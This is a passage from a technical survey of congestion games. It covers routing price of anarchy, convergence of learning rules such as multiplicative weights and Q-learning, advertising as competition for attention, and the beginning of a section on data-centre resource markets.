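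Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, extend this picture to nonatomic networks with many origins and destinations. They assume continuous costs that never fall with load, and vary the amount of traffic between each origin and destination. The ratio changes smoothly for almost all combinations of demand, and has kinks only where the set of routes in use changes. With affine costs, the ratio is highest on the boundary of any region of demands in which the routes used at equilibrium and those used in the best pattern both stay the same, and each change in the equilibrium routes comes at exactly twice the demand of the corresponding change in the best pattern. In Pigou's example, the ratio peaks at $D = 1$, where drivers start using the wide road, although they should start at $D = 1/2$.

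These results describe where the peaks lie but not how high they are in any particular city. Wang and colleagues cite empirical studies of real road networks, which found that the ratio fluctuates with demand, stays far below the worst-case bounds and returns to 1 when traffic is very heavy. A ratio near 1 at rush hour means that directing the same cars along other routes would hardly help, even if traffic is flowing badly.

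## Whether players who adapt settle down, 2000 to 2026

Rosenthal's potential guarantees that players who switch one at a time eventually stop. But drivers and programs usually choose at about the same time, based on earlier costs, so the potential may not fall even if every player is trying to lower her own cost. Whether they settle down depends largely on how strongly they react to the most recent costs.

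### Moving at the same time

Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, use a two-server example to explain why simultaneous adjustment can go on forever. Two users are both on server A, and a server costs each of its users $n$ when it has $n$ users. Either user could cut her cost from 2 to 1 by moving to server B alone. If both move in the same round, they share B, each still has a cost of 2, and both have the same reason to move back. The potential would fall from 3 to 2 if one user moved alone, but it stays at 3 when both move.

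Larger groups have the same problem when they act on old information. Brooker (2012) describes computers that send requests to a group of servers and rely on a saved copy of the servers' loads, because constantly sharing exact loads takes a lot of resources. The requests then crowd onto whichever server was quiet when the copy was made.

Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* (2000) analysed this problem with a queueing model. Tasks arrive at random, service times are exponential, and each task goes to a server chosen using queue lengths from $T$ seconds earlier. For example, there might be 100 servers that can each process one task a second, 90 arrivals a second, and a bulletin board that shows new queue lengths once a second. If every task joins the shortest queue on the board, all 90 tasks from each second join the same queue. That server needs a minute and a half to clear them,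 while the other 99 receive nothing new during that second.

He proposes that each task pick two servers at random and join the one with the shorter posted queue. In the example, only one task in fifty has the apparently emptiest server among its two, so that server receives about 1.8 tasks in the next second instead of 90. It would receive 0.9 if tasks ignored the board. According to a summary of *How Useful is Old Information?*, always choosing the least loaded server works badly with stale data, even if updates arrive continuously but late. Choosing the better of two random servers performs about as well as rules with perfect information.

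Comparing two servers also helps when the loads are current. If $n$ tasks each pick one of $n$ servers at random, the busiest server gets about $\log n/\log\log n$ tasks, as with the parallel links of the previous section. *The Power of Two Random Choices*, by Mitzenmacher, Richa and Sitaraman, considers tasks that arrive one after another and each join the less loaded of two random servers. The busiest server then gets about $\log\log n/\log 2$ tasks plus a constant, so going from a thousand servers to a million adds only about one task to its load.

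### Regret and the multiplicative-weights rule

Two random choices limit how many tasks react to the same news. Learning rules can achieve something similar by making each player change her behaviour only a little after each round. The usual test of such a rule is regret, which the previous section introduced. Over $T$ rounds it equals

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\text{cost paid in round } t) \;-\; \min_s \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\text{cost of strategy } s \text{ in round } t)$$

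A rule minimises regret if the average regret per round, $R_T/T$, tends to zero whatever the other players do. The two users who keep jumping together each have a cost of 2 in every round. If one of them had stayed on A, she would have met the other in half the rounds, and her average cost would have been 1.5. Her average regret therefore stays at 0.5 per round, so she cannot keep jumping like this forever if her rule minimises regret.

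The best-known rule with low regret is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. It requires full feedback and works as follows:

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an option at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, observe what every option would have cost.
4. Multiply each option's weight by $(1-\varepsilon)^c$, where $c$ is its cost in that round and $\varepsilon$ is a step size between 0 and 1.
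5. Return to step 2 with the new weights.

If the step size is 0.1 and two servers cost 2 and 1 in the first round, their weights become 0.81 and 0.9, and the probability of choosing the higher-cost server falls from 50% to 47.4%. Once an option has cost 20 more than another in total, its weight is only 12% of the other's.

A player with a very small step is slow to abandon a bad option, and one with a large step overreacts to single rounds. Over $T$ rounds, a step of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ balances these problems. With $m$ options, this step keeps average regret below $2\sqrt{\ln m/T}$ times the highest possible cost, a standard bound that Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) discuss in *The route to chaos in routing games*. For ten options, the bound is about 30% of the highest possible cost over 100 rounds and 3% over 10,000.

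### From low regret to equilibrium

In many games, players with low regret can cycle without approaching an equilibrium. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett proved in *Routing Without Regret* (2010, first presented in 2006) that in nonatomic congestion games, play is eventually near equilibrium on most days if costs have bounded slopes and all drivers minimise regret. For example, in the long run, on 99% of days, at most 1% of drivers could reduce their cost by more than a small amount by changing route. Any stricter tolerance can also be met, but it takes longer. Drivers can use different rules and need not know anything about each other's.

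Beckmann's sum from the 1950s gives a short way to see why. Let $V(x)$ be the sum at loads $x$, let $x^t$ be the loads on day $t$, and let $x^*$ be the equilibrium loads. Because $V$ is convex, it never lies below its tangents, which gives

$$V(x^t) - V(x^*) \;\le\; \sum_r c_r(x^t_r)\,(x^t_r - x^*_r)$$

The right side is the drivers' delay on day $t$ minus the delay they would have had on the equilibrium routes, with each road as slow as it was that day. Averaged over all days, this difference cannot exceed the drivers' average regret, because the equilibrium routes are one fixed assignment and regret compares each driver's delay with the delay on her best fixed route. So, averaged over all days, $V$ exceeds its minimum by no more than the average regret. Since $V$ is never below its minimum, it can be far above that minimum on only a few days.

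If some delays rise very steeply, costs can differ widely even when $V$ is near its minimum. Suppose the delay on a road jumps from zero to an hour as the last 1% of traffic arrives. That traffic adds at most 0.01 to $V$ but an hour to the journey of everyone on the road. Blum and colleagues proved that convergence time must depend to some extent on the slope, so steep costs can make convergence slow.

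Their result also allows bad days to recur forever. If traffic is at equilibrium except on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when everyone takes the worst road, only 100 of the first 10,000 days are bad and average regret tends to zero, but the pattern never settles. Krichene, Drighès and Bayen (2014), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, distinguish convergence on average from convergence of the daily traffic. Low regret brings traffic to equilibrium on average, but the daily traffic converges only if the learning rule meets a further condition.

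Their condition is that the rule approximates the replicator equation, a model of gradual change from evolutionary biology. If $x_p$ is the share of drivers on route $p$, $c_p$ is the cost of the route and $\bar c$ is the average cost over all drivers, then

$$\frac{dx_p}{dt} = x_p\,(\bar c - c_p)$$

Drivers shift from routes that cost more than average to routes that cost less. Under this equation, $V$ falls at a rate equal to the variance of costs among drivers, so it keeps falling until all routes in use cost the same. Multiplicative weights follows the equation closely when its steps are small. Krichene and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges to equilibrium if the steps shrink towards zero at a suitable rate, such as $1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$.

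### Which equilibria survive

Atomic games often have several equilibria, and *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (2016) points out that players who merely have low regret may end up in the worst one. Robert Kleinberg, Georgios Piliouras and Éva Tardos showed in 2009 that players who use multiplicative weights usually avoid some of the wasteful equilibria.

In one equilibrium, two users each toss a coin to choose between two identical servers, A and B. If user 1 begins to favour A even slightly, B has the lower expected cost for user 2. User 2 then shifts towards B, which makes A still better for user 1. This continues until each user has her own server, and their expected total cost falls from 3 to 2.

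Kleinberg and his co-authors call an equilibrium weakly stable if, whenever one player who randomises commits to one of her options, every other player remains indifferent among the options they were using. The coin-toss equilibrium is not weakly stable, because user 2 strictly prefers B once user 1 commits to A. Kleinberg and his co-authors studied multiplicative weights in continuous time, where steps are infinitely small. According to Michou and colleagues' summary of the result, play approaches the weakly stable equilibria, which are pure unless the costs happen to satisfy some exact coincidence.

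The two users separate only if they start with different probabilities. If they start with the same probabilities and respond to expected costs, they make identical adjustments, so their probabilities stay equal. This could easily happen with two copies of the same program.

### When steps are too large

The results so far assume that steps shrink or are small enough. Palaiopanos and colleagues studied players who keep the same step size forever, and found that the outcome depends on whether they multiply an option's weight by $(1-\varepsilon)^c$ or by $1-\varepsilon c$. Most researchers had treated this difference as unimportant. The two factors are almost equal for small steps, and both versions have low regret if the steps shrink properly.

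In their example, two players choose between two servers that each cost $n/2$ per user, with a step size of 0.99995. If both players start with a 90% probability of choosing server A, the expected cost is 0.95 on A and 0.55 on B. Multiplying by the linear factors, about 0.05 and 0.45, brings both weights to about 0.045, so each player has a 50% probability of choosing A after one round. The exponential factors, $e^{-9.5}$ and $e^{-5.5}$, instead lower that probability past 50% to 14%. In the next round the players overshoot in the other direction, and they eventually alternate between about 14% and 86%.

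Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that the linear version converges in every congestion game, even if players use different step sizes. The expected value of Rosenthal's potential falls in every round until play stops changing. Each player's step size $\varepsilon$ must be small enough to keep $1-\varepsilon c$ positive at the highest possible cost $c$, so players must know that cost and use smaller steps when it is larger.

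Chotibut and colleagues studied the exponential version in nonatomic games, where the symmetric case shows exactly when steps become too large. Let the total load be $N$, with a share $x$ on server A and the rest on an identical server B. If each server's cost equals its load, the costs are $Nx$ and $N(1-x)$. It is convenient to write the factor $(1-\varepsilon)^c$ as $e^{-\eta c}$, where $\eta = \ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$ is almost the same as $\varepsilon$ for small steps. One round then multiplies the odds $x/(1-x)$ by

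$$e^{-\eta N(2x-1)}$$

Near the even split, write $x = \tfrac12 + \delta$. The logarithm of the odds is about $4\delta$, and one round lowers it by $2\eta N\delta$. The new deviation is therefore about

$$\Big(1 - \frac{\eta N}{2}\Big)\,\delta$$

When $\eta N$ is below 2, users approach the even split from one side. Between 2 and 4 they overshoot it, but by less each time. Above 4, each overshoot is larger than the last until the shares settle into a cycle. The table shows the shares under the exact rule when 60% of users start on server A.

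| $\eta N$ | Share on A after 1, 2 and 3 rounds | Long-run behaviour | Long-run average cost divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55%, 53%, 51% | Even split | 1 |
| 3 | 45%, 52%, 49% | Even split | 1 |
| 5 | 36%, 70%, 24% | Alternates between 14% and 86% | 1.50 |
| 10 | 17%, 99%, 1% | Alternates between about 1% and 99% | 1.97 |

With a step size of 0.01, the even split is stable up to a load of about 398. Smaller steps raise this limit but don't remove it. The price of anarchy is 1 here, since the only equilibrium is also the best outcome. Yet as demand grows, average cost approaches twice the minimum, the same as if all users chose the same server in every round. The two players studied by Palaiopanos and colleagues follow the same formula with 5 in place of $\eta N$, which explains their 14% and 86%.

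If the servers differ, suppose they cost $\alpha$ and $\beta$ times their loads. The equilibrium share on the first server is $b = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the same calculation shows that it is stable only while

$$\eta N < 2\Big(\frac1\alpha + \frac1\beta\Big)$$

Above this limit, the behaviour can be more complicated than a two-step cycle. Chotibut and colleagues found that when the equilibrium share is 70%, rising demand makes the shares alternate first between two values, then among four, and eventually follow no repeating pattern. They proved that any difference between the servers leads to chaos once demand is high enough. By chaos they mean that the system has cycles of every length and uncountably many starting points whose paths keep coming close together and separating again. The theorem does not show that most starting points lead to such paths, and in some cases nearly all of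 them could still lead to a stable cycle.

Even in chaos, the long-run average share on each server equals the equilibrium share exactly. Each round changes the logarithm of the odds by a fixed multiple of $b - x$, where $b$ is the equilibrium share and $x$ is the current share. The odds stay within fixed limits, so these changes must average zero over time. Someone who saw only monthly averages could not tell this traffic from traffic at equilibrium, even if it were far from equilibrium every day.

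### Growing demand and the size of regret

These fluctuations produce lasting regret. With two identical servers, each server's cost averages $N/2$ over time, so a user would have averaged $N/2$ by always choosing the same one. In the 14% and 86% cycle, her average cost is about $0.75N$ because she is usually on the crowded server, and her regret stays at about $0.25N$ per round. The previous section's bounds on average social cost allow for this regret, but they are useful only when it is small.

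Shrinking steps eventually reduce regret, but a guarantee that looks strong may still allow poor outcomes. If $N$ users share 100 identical servers whose costs equal their loads, each user's cost at equilibrium is $N/100$. After 10,000 rounds, the standard bound keeps average regret below 4.3% of the worst possible cost, $N$. This limit is more than four times the equilibrium cost, so the bound alone does not rule out an average cost five times as high as at equilibrium.

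Chotibut and colleagues illustrate this point with New York. Regret looks tiny if one measures delays as fractions of the jam that would form if every driver in the city took the same road, but regret measured in hours could take centuries of commuting to become negligible.

Higher demand also delays stability. With two identical servers, total demand $N$ and a step of $1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, the even split becomes stable only after about $N^2/16$ rounds. For a demand of 10,000, that is more than six million rounds. If demand keeps growing faster than $4\sqrt{t}$, the even split never becomes stable.

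By contrast, *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) proves that very heavy traffic wastes little at equilibrium under certain conditions on costs, as described in the previous section. Both results can hold for the same network, because users may not reach the equilibrium even when it wastes little.

How much the instability matters for real traffic depends on how drivers' reactions change with demand. If demand doubles and each driver reacts to an extra minute as strongly as before, $\eta N$ doubles. If drivers instead judge a delay relative to their usual journey time, $\eta$ falls as journeys get longer, and the system may remain stable. Chotibut and colleagues assume a fixed reaction and argue that steps that keep shrinking are unrealistic, because people who used them would almost stop learning. They also cite simulations by Appavoo and colleagues of 20 mobile devices choosing among three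 wireless networks, in which multiplicative weights and a version for partial feedback did not settle and did worse than simple greedy rules.

### Q-learning on Braess's network

Failure to reach equilibrium is not always harmful, because some equilibria are wasteful. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, simulated 100 programs on a version of Braess's network with three routes. If shares $u$ and $d$ of the agents take the upper and lower routes and the rest take the connecting link, the costs are

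| Route | Cost to each agent |
|---|---|
| Upper | $2 - d$ |
| Lower | $2 - u$ |
| Across the link | $2 - u - d$ |

Crossing is never worse than taking either outer route, and at equilibrium everyone crosses, at a cost of 2 each. If the agents split evenly between the two outer routes, the cost would be 1.5 each.

The agents use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each keeps an estimate of every route's cost and usually takes the route with the lowest estimate. In 1% of rounds, she picks a route at random. After a trip with cost $c$, she updates the estimate $Q$ for the route she took:

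$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(c - Q)$$

With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.6, the estimate for the route just used moves 60% of the way to the latest cost, and the estimates for the other two routes do not change. Carissimo and colleagues ran each setting for 100,000 rounds and repeated it 40 times.

The agents often cycled, with average cost falling suddenly from near 2 towards 1.5 and then climbing back gradually as agents returned to the link. They cycled because their information was out of date, as in Mitzenmacher's queues, but here old information can help. An agent on an outer route keeps its old estimate of the cost of crossing even after that cost has fallen, and random exploration makes it try the link only about once in 300 rounds. Until it updates its estimate, it stays on a route that spares the others some delay.

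Average costs were lowest with learning rates between about 0.6 and 0.8, where cycles were short. At a rate of 0.01, cycles were long and the agents spent much of the time near the equilibrium. When agents received equally fast feedback on the routes they had not taken, both the cycles and the savings disappeared. Carissimo and colleagues describe the low-cost outcomes as tacit collusion, although the agents do not communicate or plan to cooperate.

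These savings are unlikely to last if each agent's designer can choose her learning rate. An agent does best with a rate of about 0.01 when all the others use 0.6, but she does better by learning fast when the others learn slowly. So it is not an equilibrium for all designers to choose the same rate, and the stable mixtures of rates save little or nothing compared with everyone crossing. Cooperation is also unusually easy to start on this network, because an agent who tries an outer route alone while everyone else crosses still has a cost of 2 and loses nothing by trying.

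### Fast and slow learners

Differences in learning speed can also determine who bears the burden of congestion. In January 2026, Michailidis and colleagues simulated 200 Q-learning commuters, 100 from each of two starting points, on the two-source Braess network described earlier and on a simplified map of the Amsterdam metro. They kept the average learning rate at 0.2 and varied the ratio between the two groups' rates up to 5 to 1, or about 0.33 and 0.07. They ran each simulation 40 times for 10,000 steps, reducing random exploration over time.

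On the Braess network with the extra link, two groups with equal learning rates reached a total travel time between the optimum and the equilibrium, and neither group had a lasting advantage. When the rates were unequal, the total was similar, but the faster learners had shorter journeys, and the gap was widest when the rates differed most. Both groups would have had the same travel time at equilibrium, so a researcher looking only at the total and the equilibrium would have missed the inequality.

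For the metro, Michailidis and colleagues compared the network before the North–South line opened in 2018, the current network and a possible extension. Without learning, each expansion lowers the average cost per commuter at equilibrium, from 48.5 to 36.7 and then to 33.2, and the gap between western and eastern commuters shrinks from 27 to 4.5. In all three networks, selfish choices keep the average cost as low as coordinated choices could.

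Learning changes these results most after the expansions. On the older network, the total cost eventually reached its minimum even when the groups learned at different rates, though this took thousands of steps when the rates were most unequal. On the current network, the total cost also reached its minimum, but when eastern commuters learned faster, western commuters ended up with longer journeys than in the predicted equilibrium. On the extended network, some combinations of learning rates left the total cost permanently above the minimum.

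Michailidis and colleagues treat learning speed as a stand-in for money, time and access to information, citing evidence that wealthier people explore more. They did not measure how fast real commuters learn, so their simulations show how such an inequality could arise but not how large it is in Amsterdam. Fast learning is also not always an advantage. In simulations by Carissimo and colleagues, a single slow learner gained when everyone else learned fast, but only that one agent differed from the rest, and agents never explored less over time.

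## Advertising as competition for attention, 2007 to 2026

Crowding slows down roads and servers, but a web page can nearly always hold one more advertisement. The scarce resource is viewers' attention. The amount of waste depends on whether crowding only moves attention from one advertiser to another or also reduces the total.

### Six advertisers and two sites

Suppose each visitor to a site notices one advertisement, picked at random from those on display. If a site has $V$ visitors a day and $n$ advertisements, each advertisement gets the attention of

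$$r(n) = \frac{V}{n}$$

visitors. This is a cost function with the sign reversed.

Six advertisers can each afford to advertise on only one of two sites, a large one with 900 visitors and a small one with 300. In the only stable split, five choose the large site and get 180 visitors each, while one chooses the small site and gets 300. An advertiser who moved from the large site would share the small one and get 150. The advertiser on the small site would also get 150 by moving.

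The outcome is unequal, but the advertisements together still get the attention of all 1,200 visitors, as they do in any split that uses both sites. An advertiser who becomes the $n$-th on a site gets $V/n$ visitors, all taken from the advertisers already there, so crowding redistributes attention without reducing the total.

This depends on at least one advertiser using each site. If the small site had only 140 visitors, all six advertisers would stay on the large one with 150 each, and nobody would reach the small site's visitors. It also depends on visitors noticing only one advertisement. If each could notice three, all six advertisers would choose the large site and get 450 visitors each, because the small site could offer at most 300. Their advertisements would be noticed 2,700 times in total, compared with 3,600 if three advertisers used each site.

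Advertisements can also drive visitors away. Suppose visitors again notice one advertisement each, but every advertisement after the first on a site causes a tenth of its original visitors to leave. The reward is then

$$r(n) = \frac{V}{n}\Big(1 - \frac{n-1}{10}\Big)$$

| Advertisers on large site | Advertisers on small site | Visitors per advertiser, large site | Visitors per advertiser, small site | Total |
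|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 75 | – | 450 |
| 5 | 1 | 108 | 300 | 840 |
| 4 | 2 | 157.5 | 135 | 900 |
| 3 | 3 | 240 | 80 | 960 |
| 2 | 4 | 405 | 52.5 | 1,020 |
| 1 | 5 | 900 | 36 | 1,080 |
| 0 | 6 | – | 25 | 150 |

The stable split now has four advertisers on the large site and two on the small one, for a total of 900. The highest total with all six advertising is 1,080, with one on the large site and five on the small one, because an extra advertisement loses 30 visitors on the small site and 90 on the large one. A fee for the large site worth the attention of 400 visitors would produce that split, but the five advertisers on the small site would be much worse off. The total would rise to 1,200 if each site carried one advertisement and the other four advertisers stayed away, but they have no reason to, since even a crowded site brings them some attention.

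### Too many messages

In the example, a visitor's attention is worth the same to every advertiser. When it is worth more to some, crowding can waste attention even if no visitors leave, because messages of little value displace more valuable ones. In *Information congestion*, Anderson and de Palma (2009) analyse this problem for junk mail, spam and telephone marketing, where anyone who pays to send a message can compete for the recipient's attention. They cite an estimate that 46% of bulk mail in the United States went unopened.

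In their model, each company can send one message, and companies differ in the profit they expect if the recipient reads it. Rank the companies from the most to the least profitable, and let $\pi(n)$ be the profit of the company at rank $n$. A message costs $\gamma$ to send. The recipient cannot judge messages before opening them, so if she reads $\varphi$ of the $n$ messages she gets, each has a chance $\varphi/n$ of being read. Companies keep joining until the last one just breaks even:

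$$\frac{\varphi}{n}\,\pi(n) = \gamma$$

This is a nonatomic congestion game with one resource, the recipient's attention, and the option of staying out.

Suppose 1,000 companies could each write to a household once a year, and their profits from a letter that is read range evenly from $1 down to nothing. A letter costs 10 cents to send, and the household reads 200 letters a year. About 667 companies then write, and the household reads 30% of their letters. Together, the senders earn $133 and spend $67 on sending, for a net gain of about $67.

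A tax of 70 cents a letter would leave only the 200 most profitable companies, and the household would read everything they sent. Profits would rise to $180 and the cost of sending, apart from the tax, would fall to $20, for a net gain of $160. But the tax would take $140 of that, so the senders as a group would lose unless they got some of the money back, like the drivers who paid tolls on Pigou's narrow road.

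Anderson and de Palma also let the recipient decide how much to read. She stops when the effort of opening another letter equals the benefit she expects from an average letter. If the more profitable letters are also more useful to her, a small tax on sending improves the average letter and she reads more. If sending is so expensive that she already reads everything and would gladly read more, a tax does harm and a subsidy helps, because senders ignore the benefit that an extra letter would bring her.

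When there are too many messages, a tax alone cannot produce the best outcome, because the recipient ignores the senders' profits and therefore reads too little. The best policy would also pay her to read, but she could easily collect the payment without reading anything. Broadcasters have more practical ways to hold attention, such as better programmes or prizes for attentive listeners.

Anderson and de Palma study registers such as the American Do Not Call list, assuming that people differ in how much unwanted calls annoy them. In their model, letting people opt out is better than banning the calls, since those who remain are willing to receive them. But too many people opt out, because they don't take the senders' profits into account.

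### Why a charge per message can misfire

A charge works less reliably if companies can repeat their messages. In *Shouting to be Heard in Advertising* (2013), the same two economists found that advertisers with more to gain send more messages to get noticed amid the clutter. More clutter encourages more repetition, so the same cost per message can lead to an equilibrium with few messages or one with many. Raising the cost can make every advertiser better off.

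It can also remove the wrong messages. *Costly Advertising and Information Congestion* (Jinushi, 2023) gives an example that, scaled up, has 100 companies and an audience that can take in 100 messages. Sixty companies gain $100 each if the audience notices them, and the other forty gain $1.60 each. A message costs 90 cents, and no company can send more than two. At first the sixty send two messages each and the forty send one each, so 160 messages compete and each has a 62.5% chance of being noticed.

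When the cost rises to $1.60, the forty small senders stop sending. The other sixty still send two messages each, because the second raises the chance of being noticed from 83% to 97%, which is worth about $14 to the sender. Duplicates now take up 42% of the audience's attention, up from 23%.

The best outcome is for each of the 100 companies to send one message. This is an equilibrium even at the original cost of 90 cents, since repetition is pointless when the audience notices every message the first time. But no single change in the cost can move the companies from the noisy equilibrium to this one. At a cost above $1 the small senders leave, and at a lower cost the large ones keep repeating their messages. Jinushi's solution is to raise the cost until nobody sends anything, then lower it gradually until congestion is about to return. The alternative is to pay for every company's first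 message. Both are expensive, and the first would temporarily shut down all advertising.

The charge does less harm in this example when measured in money instead of duplicates. Subtracting 90 cents per message from the senders' gains leaves about $5,050 before the increase and $5,730 after it, out of a possible $5,970. The small senders gain so little that losing them hardly matters, unless their messages are worth more to the audience than to the senders themselves.

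### Platforms that share an audience

The owners of websites and television channels decide how many advertisements to carry. An owner who controlled all of a viewer's attention would never sell more advertisements than the viewer could take in, because the extra ones would lower the price without increasing the number the viewer took in. Anderson and Peitz (2023), in *Ad Clutter, Time Use, and Media Diversity*, show that owners have less reason to limit advertising when viewers divide their time among several platforms. Each owner then treats attention as common property, and less popular platforms carry more advertising.

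Suppose a viewer can take in 10 advertisements in an evening and sees 16 on a popular channel and 4 on a minor one. She takes in half of each channel's advertisements, which is 8 from the popular channel and 2 from the minor one. If the popular channel shows her 10% more, the number she takes in from it rises by less than 2%, because most of the advertisements competing with the new ones are its own. If the minor channel shows her 10% more, the number she takes in from it rises by nearly 8%, because the new ones compete mostly with the popular channel's. To sell the extra space, either channel has to lower its price and attract advertisers who value it less. The minor channel is therefore more likely to profit from the increase.

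New channels strengthen every channel's incentive to show more advertisements. If a viewer divides her time between two similar channels and one shows 1% more advertisements, the number she notices on that channel rises by about 0.5%. With four channels, the increase is about 0.75%. Anderson and Peitz prove that the entry of a new channel raises advertising on every existing channel as long as viewers see more advertisements than they can take in. In models where viewers have unlimited attention, entry reduces advertising because channels compete for viewers by showing fewer advertisements.

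A new channel gives viewers more variety, but the other channels then show more advertising and less programming per hour. Viewers can end up worse off, as in the 2019 version's example of much weaker channels joining a few good ones. A merger, by contrast, reduces advertising. The merged company suffers more of the congestion it causes, so it shows fewer advertisements, and its rivals then do the same.

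The evidence on television partly fits. Anderson and Peitz cite Nielsen data from 2009 and 2013 showing that American broadcast networks had larger audiences than cable networks and carried less advertising. They also cite a report by the bank UBS that network groups with small audiences carried more advertising. Its author offers a simpler explanation, that groups with poor ratings add advertisements to support their revenue. Anderson and Peitz describe the general evidence on audience size and advertising as mixed.

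### Auctions for slots on a page

Search engines limit crowding by auctioning a few slots next to their results. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) describes the standard rules. Each advertiser bids an amount per click. The highest bidder gets the top slot, the next highest gets the second slot, and so on. For each click, an advertiser pays the next-highest bid below its own.

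"Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction" (2007) gives an example in which the top slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 100. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. If they bid these amounts, the first pays the second's bid of $4 a click, the second pays the third's bid of $2, and neither can gain by changing its own bid. If the second advertiser bid $3 instead, the first would pay $3 a click for the same slot. In a congestion game a resource's cost depends only on its load, but here each slot always holds one advertiser and its price still changes with the next bid down.

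Treating each possible bid as a separate resource would not make the auction a congestion game, and neither would any other construction. Every congestion game has a potential function, so if players change their choices one at a time and return to where they started, the changes in payoff for whoever moves at each step must add up to zero. In the auction, they do not add up to zero when the third advertiser's bid stays at $2 and the other two change theirs as follows.

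| Bids before | Bids after | Who changes | Change in its profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $3 | $5 and $4 | Advertiser 2 | 0 |
| $5 and $4 | $3.50 and $4 | Advertiser 1 | –$400 |
| $3.50 and $4 | $3.50 and $3 | Advertiser 2 | +$100 |
| $3.50 and $3 | $5 and $3 | Advertiser 1 | 0 |

The changes add up to –$300, so this auction is not a congestion game under any choice of resources.

An earlier design, which Overture used from 1997, charged advertisers their own bids and had no pure equilibrium. In Edelman and colleagues' example with the same three advertisers, the second bids $2.01 to beat the third, the first bids $2.02 to get the top slot, the second answers with $2.03, and so on. Advertisers used software to revise their bids constantly. In 2002 Google introduced the rule of paying the next-highest bid, which Overture later adopted.

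Although the auction has no potential function, its prices can do the work of a marginal-cost toll. Varian (2005), in *Position Auctions*, gives each slot $s$ a fixed number of clicks $x_s$. An advertiser who values a click at $v$ and gets slot $s$ earns

$$(v - b_{s+1})\,x_s$$

where $b_{s+1}$ is the bid just below. Without the first advertiser in the example, the second would move up and gain 100 clicks worth $4 each, and the third would gain 100 clicks worth $2 each. The first advertiser's presence therefore costs the others $600 an hour, which is exactly what it pays if the second bids $3. Varian and Edelman and colleagues independently found that the auction always has an equilibrium like this, in which all advertisers pay for the harm they cause the others. Others exist in which they pay more, as when all three bid their true values and the first pays $800.

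Varian's formula assumes that the number of clicks on a slot does not depend on which advertisements fill the other slots. Ghosh and Mahdian (2008) drop this assumption in *Externalities in Online Advertising*. They study companies that sell potential customers' contact details to several advertisers at once. They point out that a Honda dealer may lose more from a Toyota dealer's presence than from a Ford dealer's. The anonymity assumption in congestion games rules out such differences between competitors.

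In Ghosh and Mahdian's model, a customer compares all the offers she sees and takes at most one, so adding an advertiser can reduce the total value even when there is plenty of space. If every customer prefers offer B to offer A, but a sale is worth $10 to A's advertiser and $1 to B's, showing both offers is worth $1, while showing only A is worth $10. Ghosh and Mahdian proved that even approximating the best set of advertisers is hard when customers' preferences can take any form. The problem becomes easy in some special cases, such as when the advertisers can be arranged in a line and each customer prefers those closer to her favourite.

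The order of advertisements in a list also matters. If readers start at the top and may stop at any point, an advertisement harms only the ones below it. An advertisement that satisfies readers or puts them off does more harm than one they pass over, because it makes them more likely to stop. The number of advertisements on the page is a poor measure of these effects.

### Where the congestion game fits best

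A congestion game describes advertising best when the seller fixes the price in advance, all the advertisements on a site have a similar chance of being seen, and the advertisers sell unrelated products. The fixed price is a constant in the site's cost function. Advertisers may value attention differently, provided each values a visitor's attention equally on every site. Dividing an advertiser's payoffs by that value leaves its preferences unchanged. Advertisers then differ only in how much the fixed price matters to them, which the game can represent with private resources, each used by only one advertiser. If an advertiser's customers visit some sites more than others, its rewards are player-specific. A pure equilibrium is still guaranteed if each advertiser chooses one site and crowding never helps.

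Many websites sell space at fixed prices. Mela, Roos and Sousa (2025), in *Advertiser Learning in Direct Advertising Markets*, cite an estimate that 75% of the $130 billion-a-year display advertising market consists of direct purchases rather than purchases through exchanges that auction each showing. They study a network of blogs between 2006 and 2009, where an advertiser paid a posted price to show an advertisement to every visitor for a set period. The price depended on the length of the period, not the number of visitors. A typical purchase in their main sample lasted a week, cost $800 and produced about 821,000 showings.

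These advertisers were far from the equilibrium of a game in which everyone knows the rewards. They tried many sites before settling on a few. Their choices imply that the median advertiser expected 0.177% of showings at a new site to lead to a click, while the actual median was 0.045%. For a typical purchase, a click would cost about 55 cents at the expected rate and about $2.20 at the actual rate. Advertisers saw the clicks from each site, but only after paying for the whole period. This was still more information than the single sales total in Cui and colleagues' bandit-feedback example.

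Mela and colleagues estimate that if the network had pooled its data to predict how each advertisement would do on each site, the median advertiser would have gained 18% in value over six months. Among the 20 largest sites, the median site would have gained 78% in revenue. Their model does not include crowding. Advertisers would gain less than estimated if better predictions sent many of them to the same sites and visitors' attention there was limited.

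## Data-centre servers and language-model services, 2009 to 2026

The four-user server game leaves out much of what happens in a data centre. Real jobs need processors, memory and disk together. Processors that speed up at the same time can trip a circuit breaker, and failed jobs return in the next round. Researchers who added these features had to redefine load and, in some cases, what counts as a good outcome.

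### A market inside Google

Large companies have traditionally given each engineering team a quota of computing capacity. The planners who set these quotas by hand rarely know which teams could easily move to a less busy site. Mendelson's solution for a single shared computer was to charge for its use. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an experimental market at Google that set separate prices for processors, memory and disk in each cluster of machines.

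Teams received budgets in internal dollars and could trade with the company or each other. The starting price of resource $r$ was

$$p_r = \phi(u_r)\,k_r$$

where $k_r$ is the real cost of a unit, $u_r$ is the share already in use and $\phi$ is a multiplier that rises with use. The multiplier exceeds 1 in overused clusters and is at most 1 in underused ones. It rises steeply near full capacity but is almost flat at low use, because the company gains little when a team moves from a cluster that is 40% full to one that is 15% full.

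An auction then set the final prices:

1. Each team lists bundles that would suit it equally well, such as the same equipment in any of three clusters, and the most it would pay.
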